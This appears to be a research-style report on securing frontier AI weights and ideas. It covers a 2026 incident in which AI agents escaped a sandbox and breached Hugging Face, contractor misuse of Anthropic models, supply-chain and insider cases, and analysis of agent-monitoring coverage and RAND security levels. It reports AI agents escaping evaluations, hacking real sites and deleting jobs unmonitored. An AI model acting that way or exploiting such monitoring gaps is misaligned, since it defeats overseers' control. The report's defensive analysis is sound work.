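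The longer-term plan starts with the network. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations and barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, leaving them only a cached service for specific tasks. Firewalls outside the workloads' control enforce these limits, so a compromised workload can't change them. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.

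These changes directly address the route through Artifactory. The plan covers credentials in much less detail. OpenAI promises better monitoring of identity systems but doesn't say whether it has reduced the number of secrets that one credential can read or moved its signing keys into hardware. It may have done both and left them out of this report. OpenAI lists all the measures under "changes made", although it describes many as still in progress.

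OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying exactly what the agents had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

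OpenAI's new response targets are much faster than its response in July. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, a one-hour limit would have stopped the agents before they read the secrets. At Hugging Face, however, agents were sharing production credentials 26 minutes after the first server exposed them. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end a test if nobody answers an alert.

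## Incidents involving contractors, suppliers and insiders

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to find a way out of a sandbox, contractors, suppliers and employees start with some access because a developer gave them an account, installed their software or hired them. The incidents below range from unapproved use of a model to theft of engineering documents, but none involves a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

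### An API key at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors

AI developers hire outside companies whose staff rate models' answers and try to provoke harmful ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a few contractors at such companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key outside their assigned work to run models, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

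Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of those weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Ninety minutes is less than 0.5% of two weeks, so a faster response would have made little difference compared with noticing the key's unusual use earlier.

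The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data or core networks, according to The Next Web. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons and worries far more about distillation.

At a hypothetical rate of 100 simultaneous requests, each producing 50 tokens a second, one key could generate about 6 billion tokens in two weeks. At four bytes a token, that is roughly 24 GB of text, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model but plenty to train an imitation on. Neither account gives the amount the contractors generated, but a daily limit on each key would have capped it. Others are already distilling Anthropic's models, according to thezvi's summary of the Risk Report.

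### The April reports of access to Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) described what may be the same event. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) also mentions screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access itself is well supported.

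At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A spokesperson gave the statement to the news agency AFP, and Daily Sabah carried it in *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

| Detail | Press reports in April | Risk Report in August, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
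| Who got in | Forum members, one of whom worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | The contractor's credentials and a guess at where the model was | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From its announcement, two weeks before Bloomberg's article | About two weeks |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones, according to Bloomberg's source | Models outside their assigned work |
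| Reach beyond the vendor | No sign of any | No access to weights, customer data or core networks |
| How it ended | The group still had access, according to Bloomberg | Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it |

These are probably the same event, because the month, model, vendor route and two-week period all match. But Anthropic's public statements don't settle the question, The Next Web doesn't connect the key to the forum, and the accounts differ on who was involved and how they got in. The claim that the group still had access could have been out of date by the time Bloomberg published it. Two separate events would be worse, because they would mean that people at Anthropic's vendors reached its most restricted model by two routes within weeks.

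The press account also shows the weakness of hiding a model instead of restricting access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The guess should not have given them access, because a contractor's credentials should work only for the models they are assigned to.

### Fifty thousand contractors without filters or logs

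The Risk Report also describes a longer failure on the same human-feedback platforms, this time involving authorized users. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on any of the platforms' traffic because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time.

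Anthropic later used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378, because a random sample of 30 would include no concerning transcripts about one time in five even if 5% of the 378 were concerning. The search could also have missed concerning transcripts.

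Outside vendors had vetted these workers, so the vendors' hiring checks had in effect become part of Anthropic's access control. Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of the vendors. Its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### Suppliers of data and software

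The forum's guess about Mythos depended on information about Anthropic's practices that leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware traces the leak to a compromise of LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. The tampered LiteLLM package therefore helped strangers find a restricted Anthropic model, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by patching its own machines.

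In May 2026, a compromise of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, reached OpenAI more directly. Attackers got their code into the project's automated release process, took a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish versions of the libraries that stole credentials. An outside researcher noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes, but some users had already installed them.

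By OpenAI's own account, the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI reported no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data or production systems, or altered its software. The repositories held certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it replaced them and told Mac users to update. It also said the two devices had not yet received newer settings that would have blocked the download.

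Signing would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious versions came from the project's real release process and carried valid provenance attestations. A user who checked for the correct publisher would still have accepted them. Users who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided them, because researchers had exposed the attack by then. This wait also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

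In the other case that month, the AI security vendor HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The attackers had copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer thought the attackers had inflated the figure, and the number of victims is unknown.

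A signature could have helped here only if OpenAI had signed the genuine files and users had required OpenAI's signature before running anything. A tool that checked only whether a signature was valid would have approved files the impostor had signed himself. Someone who finds a model through a list of popular downloads may not know which account is genuine, but a company can decide this once for all its staff by allowing downloads only from named publishers.

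### Engineers who copied files

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential material in May 2022 about the chips in Google's AI data centers and the software that joins them into a supercomputer. He pasted it into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He kept uploading files for about a year while also building ties with technology companies in China.

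Google discovered how much he had copied only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Many of the controls on model weights would have done little against Ding. He had permission to read the documents, so stronger authentication wouldn't have stopped him. With an outbound limit of 1 megabyte per second, a 2 TB model would take 23 days to transfer, but a thousand one-megabyte PDF files would take only 17 minutes. A rule blocking uploads of work files to personal accounts would have come closer to stopping him, provided that it could detect the material after he had pasted it into another program.

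In August 2025, xAI brought a similar but still unproven case, a civil suit accusing its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The company said its security logs had revealed the copying. A civil suit requires a lower standard of proof than the criminal verdict against Ding did.

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public because no customer data had been taken and its executives believed the intruder was a private individual. Public reporting does not explain how the intruder got in.

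Some insiders do damage by accident. In another failure from Anthropic's Risk Report, which thezvi describes, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task in a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of outdated instructions. One of them deleted other people's jobs, apparently by mistake, which is how Anthropic noticed. If the agents had only read files, they might have run much longer before anyone noticed.

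The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). An employee like Ding could fall into either of the groups now excluded, depending on how Anthropic judged his methods and his backers.

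### Comparing the routes in

| Case | First point of access | Type of loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | A vendor's platform | Unapproved use of models, possibly their outputs | An outside tip |
| TanStack and OpenAI, 2026 | A trusted software package | Credentials | An outside researcher exposed the package |
| False OpenAI repository, 2026 | A download under a false name | Users' passwords | A security company's investigation |
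| Anthropic's unmonitored agents, 2026 | An employee's own permissions | Deleted jobs | The deletions |
| Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | An employee's own permissions | Technical documents | His public role at a start-up |
| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | An employee's own permissions | Technical documents | Security logs, according to xAI |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Not public | Technical ideas | Not public |

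In most of these cases the attacker or employee began with a contractor's account, a familiar package or a staff login that the victim already trusted. Agents in the July 2026 incident also started with a valid credential. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory against the machine's operator, would probably have made little difference. Only the TanStack attackers are known to have read a machine's memory, and they did it with code already running on that machine, which this encryption doesn't prevent. Narrower permissions would have helped in several cases, especially where a contractor could reach models he had no reason to use.

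The losses differ most in whether the victim can reverse them. Anthropic could cancel the contractors' key, and OpenAI could replace its certificates. Google could have Ding prosecuted but couldn't remove what he had learned. Cancelling a key stops further misuse of a model but doesn't recover outputs that someone has already saved for distillation.

The table also overrepresents insider cases, which prosecutors and civil courts make public, and attacks through open-source packages, which many outside researchers watch. A state's intrusion into a private cluster gets neither kind of scrutiny, so the table can't show which route attackers use most.

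### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

No developer is known to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. The older leaks RAND counts show that weights can get out, but they provide little evidence about theft from today's better-defended companies.

A theft of model weights becomes public only if the developer notices the intrusion, works out that the intruder copied weights, and then discloses the theft or someone else reveals it. If the chances of these steps were 40%, 50% and 50%, only one theft in ten would become public.

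The table shows how much seeing no sign of a theft should lower the estimated chance that one has happened, under different assumptions. It starts from an invented 20% chance and applies Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

| Chance that a theft would have become public | Chance that one happened, given that none is public |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
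| 90% | 2% |

If most thefts stay hidden, the absence of a public case should barely change anyone's estimate of how common they are. It would be strong evidence that thefts are rare only if developers nearly always detected and announced them.

The incidents above give reasons to doubt both. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. At Anthropic, an outsider had to report the contractors' access, and thezvi notes that the company didn't notice its models had hacked real websites during a test until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. Deleted jobs and an overloaded package server drew attention to agents, but copying a file needn't disturb anything. A thief can run the stolen model on his own machines, where the developer has no logs, and a state that wanted the model for its own use would have no reason to reveal that it had a copy.

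However, an undetected theft of model weights is less likely than an undetected copy of a PDF, because weights are large, developers watch them more closely than engineering documents, and a thief who sold access to a stolen model might reveal the theft. Nobody outside the companies can say how much less likely it is.

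## What developers report about their own controls

Outsiders learn how a developer guards its weights mostly from what the developer publishes, which may include controls that are only planned. Companies also withhold details that could help an attacker, so a control they don't mention may still exist.

OpenAI's list of changes after July 2026 includes both finished and unfinished work. Anthropic's record is easier to examine because the company has described its security repeatedly since May 2025, and its later documents show gaps in the earlier ones.

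### The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matched a model's protection to its dangerous abilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed it. The security half of the standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

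In May 2025, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls. The one it considered most unusual was a limit on how fast data could leave the environments that hold weights. It called this limit preliminary, and expected it to become low enough "over time" that an intruder would struggle to remove a model unnoticed. The work had a more immediate benefit, because engineers first had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems.

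Anthropic also required two-party authorization, described earlier, for access to weights. On staff devices, it introduced allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. It claimed that allowlisting and monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware. An attacker who misuses an approved program could still get past the allowlist.

For code repositories containing weights or security systems, Anthropic required signed commits, extra reviews of some changes and a named team responsible for critical files. Claude helped to review routine changes. The company also checked signatures in its build process, using the SLSA framework, and set traps for intruders.

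About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5% to 10% that the policy expected. That figure measures effort but doesn't show how well the company's systems were protected. The list of future work is more revealing, because it includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some people or systems could evidently avoid some controls, but Anthropic didn't say how many, or which controls.

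### Attackers outside the standard

ASL-3 covers criminal gangs, hacktivists, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and state hackers who attack widely without a particular target. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights.

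A company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3. A system at SL3 should likely thwart insiders who start with significant access, but many of those insiders are outside ASL-3's scope.

Anthropic's reason for excluding states changed within a year. In May 2025 it said that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said instead that defending against them would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved. Unlike the earlier reason, which concerned only what a state would gain from theft, this one implies that a determined state could probably steal a model.

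Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than its own standard requires. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy Anthropic adopted in early 2026 recommends that developers reach RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The policy separates these recommendations from what Anthropic will do alone.

### Staff at cloud companies

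Critics have disputed whether Anthropic met even its own narrower standard, because its models also run on other companies' machines. In February 2026, Anthropic said customers could use its main models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, among other places. Some of those companies' staff have physical access to the machines, and ordinary accelerators hold weights in usable form while running a model.

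All three companies also develop AI models. A corporate espionage team working for one of them could start with physical access to a competitor's weights, and ASL-3 explicitly covers such teams. On this argument, Anthropic's weights are only as safe as the least secure company that hosts them.

In Anthropic's defense, the standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covers, and a technician with access to a machine that processes weights looks like one. Anthropic also promises protection against only "most" attackers. The standard applies to models in a partner's environment, where Anthropic said that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access to deployed models.

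The first answer depends on who counts as an insider. Anthropic defined the term alongside the words "internal employees", which would normally mean its own staff. If technicians at a cloud company aren't insiders, the standard covers an espionage team that includes them. If they are insiders, the standard excludes a large group of people whom Anthropic didn't hire and can't dismiss.

A clearer definition would settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, but the safety of the weights depends on whether a few employees of a cloud company could take usable weights from a running machine before anyone stopped them. An independent team could test this by starting with an ordinary technician's access and trying to take the weights. Anthropic describes penetration tests and simulated attacks in its 2025 report, but no test of this kind.

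### From required controls to risk reports

In early 2026 Anthropic stopped defining its safety levels by lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It kept the general aims and began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A rigid list can force a company to keep an outdated control, but it also gives outsiders something definite to check. Thezvi reads the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

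The February report names ten controls on weights. Five appeared in some form in 2025: egress limits, a second approver, allowlisting, hardware keys and centralized monitoring. The other five were already familiar in outline, but Anthropic now described them more precisely:

- Only company-managed devices that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter.
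- Accounts with privileged cloud access must authenticate again every hour.
- Network boundaries separate environments of different sensitivity.
- Sensitive systems reject privileged requests from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

The last of these has the same limit as binding a token to one machine, because an attacker already inside an approved network can still use what they steal.

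Anthropic removed an appendix and part of its description of two-party approval, citing public safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, found the same ten controls in the next report. Anthropic had redacted the caveats on six without identifying which six. Readers therefore learn the purpose of all ten controls but not the shortcomings of six, and will tend to overestimate the system's strength.

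The list stayed the same even though Anthropic had been hardening the systems behind it since April. A list of controls can't show how many machines each one covers or how many exceptions it has, so security can improve or decline a good deal without changing the list.

### How much agent activity Anthropic checks

The Risk Reports contain more detail about monitoring AI agents than about protecting weights. Anthropic uses a model to read records of other models' actions and flag suspicious ones. In February, Anthropic said this check covered at least 10% of code edits and commands made through its coding agent, for more than 90% of employees. It produced around 10,000 alerts a week. After software removed common false alarms, a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

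In tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. Only five tests used real records, which staff had edited to include an attack, and the monitor caught all five. These results are encouraging, but few of the tests closely resembled ordinary work.

Employees are a weaker check. The coding agent usually asks its user before running an unfamiliar command, but Anthropic found this review ineffective against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic attributes this to habit, since nearly all the commands people review are harmless. Carlucci and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure from public documents, and Anthropic has seen signs of it among its own staff.

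The August report gives monitoring rates for different kinds of internal traffic, and the blogger's review reproduces these rates. The last column below shows the chance that the monitor reads at least one of 100 actions, assuming it picks each one independently.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Chance it reads at least one of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning from common agent software | All | 100% |
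| Significant actions by common coding agents | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Other written reasoning that involves tools | 5% | 99% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% |

A monitor that samples 0.2% of traffic would probably miss a short theft, but not a long campaign. It would have sampled about 35 of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, but only after they happened, and it would still have had to recognize them as an attack. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

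Anthropic also conceded that the monitoring doesn't cover every agent and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It left those methods out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data, which is a sensible precaution when the monitored systems can read the report.

### The hardening effort of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a much larger change than the Risk Reports do. In early April the company concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Claude Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running more agents than the existing controls could handle. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and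 most had done so by early summer.

The company says that most of these changes came before the July incidents. Three of them bear directly on access:

| Change | What it adds | What Anthropic hasn't published |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data | A thief has fewer accounts to steal, and must more often wait for a session or request access | How many accounts had standing access before, and how many still do |
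| Clusters block all outbound traffic by default | A thief needs a permitted route out, where earlier controls limited his speed | How many exceptions exist, and who can add one |
| Internal services verify each other's identity | An intruder can't use a service just because he is on the same network | Whether every service does this |

The first change affects how to read the 2025 report, in which Anthropic said that any employee who needed access to weights had to get a second person's approval each time, for a limited period. Both statements can be true, because the 2025 rule was about employees requesting weights. Programs may have access without such a request, and so may an administrator who controls a machine that holds weights. But a reader in 2025 could easily have concluded that nobody had standing access to those systems. The new statement also doesn't give the size of the reduction,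 which could be, for example, from 500 accounts to 400 or from 500 to five.

Anthropic also says it retired some shared internal services. This may have closed indirect routes like the one through OpenAI's package mirror, although the company doesn't name the services.

The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. In the three incidents Anthropic reported on July 30, models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment and left it connected to the internet. The company now admits that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defense. A review of its own recent evaluations found no escapes but did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had used.

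Anthropic has since asked organizations that test its less restricted models to follow certain practices. A test environment should connect only to the model's interface, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Evaluators should check the configuration before every test and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic doesn't say how many organizations have agreed or how it will verify that they comply. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also covers the contractors who obtained an API key, and they too got in through a vendor's environment.

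### What is in place and what is planned

Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it last updated on October 19, 2026. The table combines the roadmap with the company's other statements. The last column is based only on the May 2025 report and the public text of February's ten controls, so Anthropic may well use some of the measures that column lists.

| Area | Described as in place | Planned | Not mentioned in the 2025 report or February's list |
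|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | A second approver, hardware keys, approved devices, hourly authentication | Further improvements from an unpublished list, by July 2027 | How many people can reach weights |
| Secrets | Rejection of privileged requests from unapproved networks | None described | Hardware modules for signing keys, and regular key replacement |
| Isolation | Separate networks, sandboxes, outbound traffic blocked by default | Serving models in isolated environments; stronger physical security at data centers | Confidential computing |
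| Signing | Signed commits, signature checks on builds, signed internal model traffic | Wider checks that answers come from the right weights | Signed checkpoints |
| Logging | Central logs, automatic alerts, sampled monitoring of agents | Central records of all critical AI development, by January 2027 | Tamper-evident logs |

The signed traffic consists of the text tokens that models receive and produce, not login tokens. Anthropic introduced these signatures while building a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The signatures have revealed one fault so far, which the company calls rare and harmless. A check like this could detect that someone had substituted a different model, but it would not prevent theft of the weights.

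In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and decided to serve some models from isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't include physical security comparable to their network isolation. Anthropic hasn't published the productivity figures, which would be useful to other developers making the same choice.

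Anthropic's July 2027 goal is to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, even though the company writes that security depends on the weakest link. If the list had 20 items, Anthropic could meet the goal by finishing 15 and leave undone the five weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. Because the list isn't public, outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

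California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act also prohibits materially false statements about following the framework. Anthropic says its Risk Reports may meet some legal requirements, but it deals with the rest in separate documents.

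SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately. It doesn't require an independent audit either. Developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company might never have to report a thief who quietly ran its model for profit, so the rule makes the absence of reported thefts only slightly more reassuring.

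The European Union's AI Act goes further on substance by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2, 2026. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, while keeping what it learns confidential. This lets someone outside the company see what the public version leaves out. The meaning of "adequate" will depend on how the Commission applies it.

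### How far outsiders can check

Full publication would help attackers, since a list of accounts exempt from two-party approval would show them whom to target. A description of how to disable monitoring could also reach the models being monitored. Anthropic gives the complete roadmap to its board, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) and to all full-time employees. Employees can challenge false claims in it, but an attacker who recruits one of them can also learn about the current defenses.

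Other figures would reveal much less to an attacker while still letting outsiders follow progress. A company could publish the percentage by which it has cut standing access, or when an outside team last tried to steal a model and whether the team succeeded.

The few outside reviews that Anthropic mentions all found something to improve. Auditors who examined the first design of its ASL-3 controls made suggestions that the company called important. According to the blogger's review, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

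METR also reviewed the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, which is not a claim about security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written with access to unpublished material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. Security claims that no outsider has examined deserve at least as much caution.

The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it didn't do so for August's. Claude reviewed that report's misalignment assessment. Its comments may be useful, but Anthropic, the company under review, trained it. Anthropic also holds certificates under general security standards such as ISO 27001. These involve outside auditors, but the standards weren't designed to test whether a state or a well-placed engineer could steal a frontier model.

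A follow-up letter published by US Rep. Casar's office complains that Anthropic hadn't fully answered questions about the July incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to publish a list of those systems, but a regulator or an independent reviewer could examine it in private.

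## What outside experts and draft standards call for

Outsiders can't inspect most of what developers describe, so public advice on protecting model weights relies heavily on experts' estimates of what attackers could do. RAND's 2024 report is the best-known collection of those estimates, and several later documents build on it.

### How RAND reached its recommendations

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at frontier AI organizations. The others were six government information security specialists, six security experts from industry and two experts on insider threats. The group therefore understood both the systems and the attackers, though those employed by AI companies may have preferred security requirements their companies could meet.

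The researchers first compiled a list of attack methods from published sources and the interviews. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. They also included a few methods that several experts said states had used, although no public evidence existed, so readers have to take the experts' word for those.

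The experts then scored the chance that one operation by the most capable attackers in each class would succeed with each method. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protections, so the scores don't show how a better-defended developer would fare. Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds.

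After the first round, RAND showed the experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack methods, so an unchallenged score may reflect either agreement or a lack of attention. The researchers ignored opinions that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that criminals couldn't use a method they had already used.

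### How the demands rise from SL1 to SL5

The table gives the main controls on access and integrity at each level. Every level also includes the controls of the levels before it.

| Level | Accounts and people | Secrets and encryption | Isolation | Code and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, least privilege, limits on shared accounts, access logs | Good password practice; encryption of weights where practical | Standard network and device security products | A check of a program's reputation before use; regular updates |
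| SL2 | Hardware keys for sensitive actions, and a log of each action | All keys in a key management system; encrypted transfers | Weights only on servers, with copies tracked | NIST's secure development framework; security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Approval by more than one person; a program to detect insider threats | Dedicated devices for weights and the data that protects them | A central weight store, with interfaces that resist copying | An inventory of software; frequent comparison of machines with a known good configuration |
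| SL4 | A delay for review; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Strong random passwords and keys; confidential computing | Isolated weight storage, with output limits built into hardware | Only approved applications; SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters the data center | No way to recover a lost key | A completely isolated network, except for models in production | Software from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers only |

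Developers can reach the first two levels mostly with existing products and established practices. At SL1, RAND advises against building security tools in-house, because a homemade tool is more likely to add a flaw than remove one. At SL3, developers have to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4, they can no longer rely on software alone for their most important protections, and the loss of productivity starts to rise steeply.

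RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped half of the attacks that reached it, two layers would let 25% through, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Eight layers would let far more through if they all depended on one login service.

General security standards cover only part of RAND's security levels. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its stricter SP 800-172 standard, or its controls for high-impact systems. It also refers them to RAND's levels, where a related NIST standard, SP 800-171, is one of dozens of items at SL3.

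The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some considered limits on outbound data extremely useful and easy to work with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Many independently praised confidential computing. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible soon but not ready for production. The attacks described earlier have since shown that someone with physical access can defeat the attestation that confidential computing depends on.

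No published trial shows that a system at any of these levels stops its intended attackers. The lower levels would be easiest to test. For SL3, a developer could give ten professionals $1 million and several months to steal a model, which matches the resources of the criminal groups that level should stop. RAND asks for a similar test at SL3, by a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. But even if ten such teams failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A realistic test of SL5 would need 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, so expert judgment will probably remain the main evidence for that level.

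### How close developers are to SL3

Thiergart's estimate that leading developers are near SL3 is an impression from May 2025. She helps lead the SL5 Task Force and works with developers' security staff, so she knows more than most outsiders. But she gave no list of controls or test results to support the estimate, and it is now well over a year old.

Other sources are vaguer about adoption. In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that organizations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting research ideas. Neither statement identifies the level any company has reached. Even a developer with nearly all of SL3's controls can have its weights stolen through the one it lacks.

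A single security level for a whole company can also be misleading. RAND treated training, research, internal use, public access and installation at a customer's site as separate environments. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential, although restrictions on shared accounts begin at SL1. OpenAI may have met much higher standards in other environments.

### Research ideas are harder to contain

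Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals an insight that halves the computing power needed therefore gains about eight months of typical progress.

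Egress limits are almost useless against the theft of training methods. At a cap of 63 kilobytes per second, copying out a 2 TB model would take a year, but a 4-kilobyte page describing a training method would take less than a tenth of a second. Participants in the study rated methods that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

The study, published on July 20, 2026, identifies 44 attack methods and defines five insight security levels, matched to the same attacker classes as the levels for weights. It mainly recommends compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know a complete technique. If 200 researchers can read everything, a spy who recruits one of them can learn it all, but if they are split into ten groups that each know a tenth, that recruit can reveal only a tenth. Compartmentalization also reduces collaboration, because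 a researcher can't combine her method with one she has never heard of.

The first two insight levels mostly extend normal company security. The third adds segmented networks and formal classification of information. At the top two, a developer might need isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these limits to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because the ideas are part of everyone's daily work.

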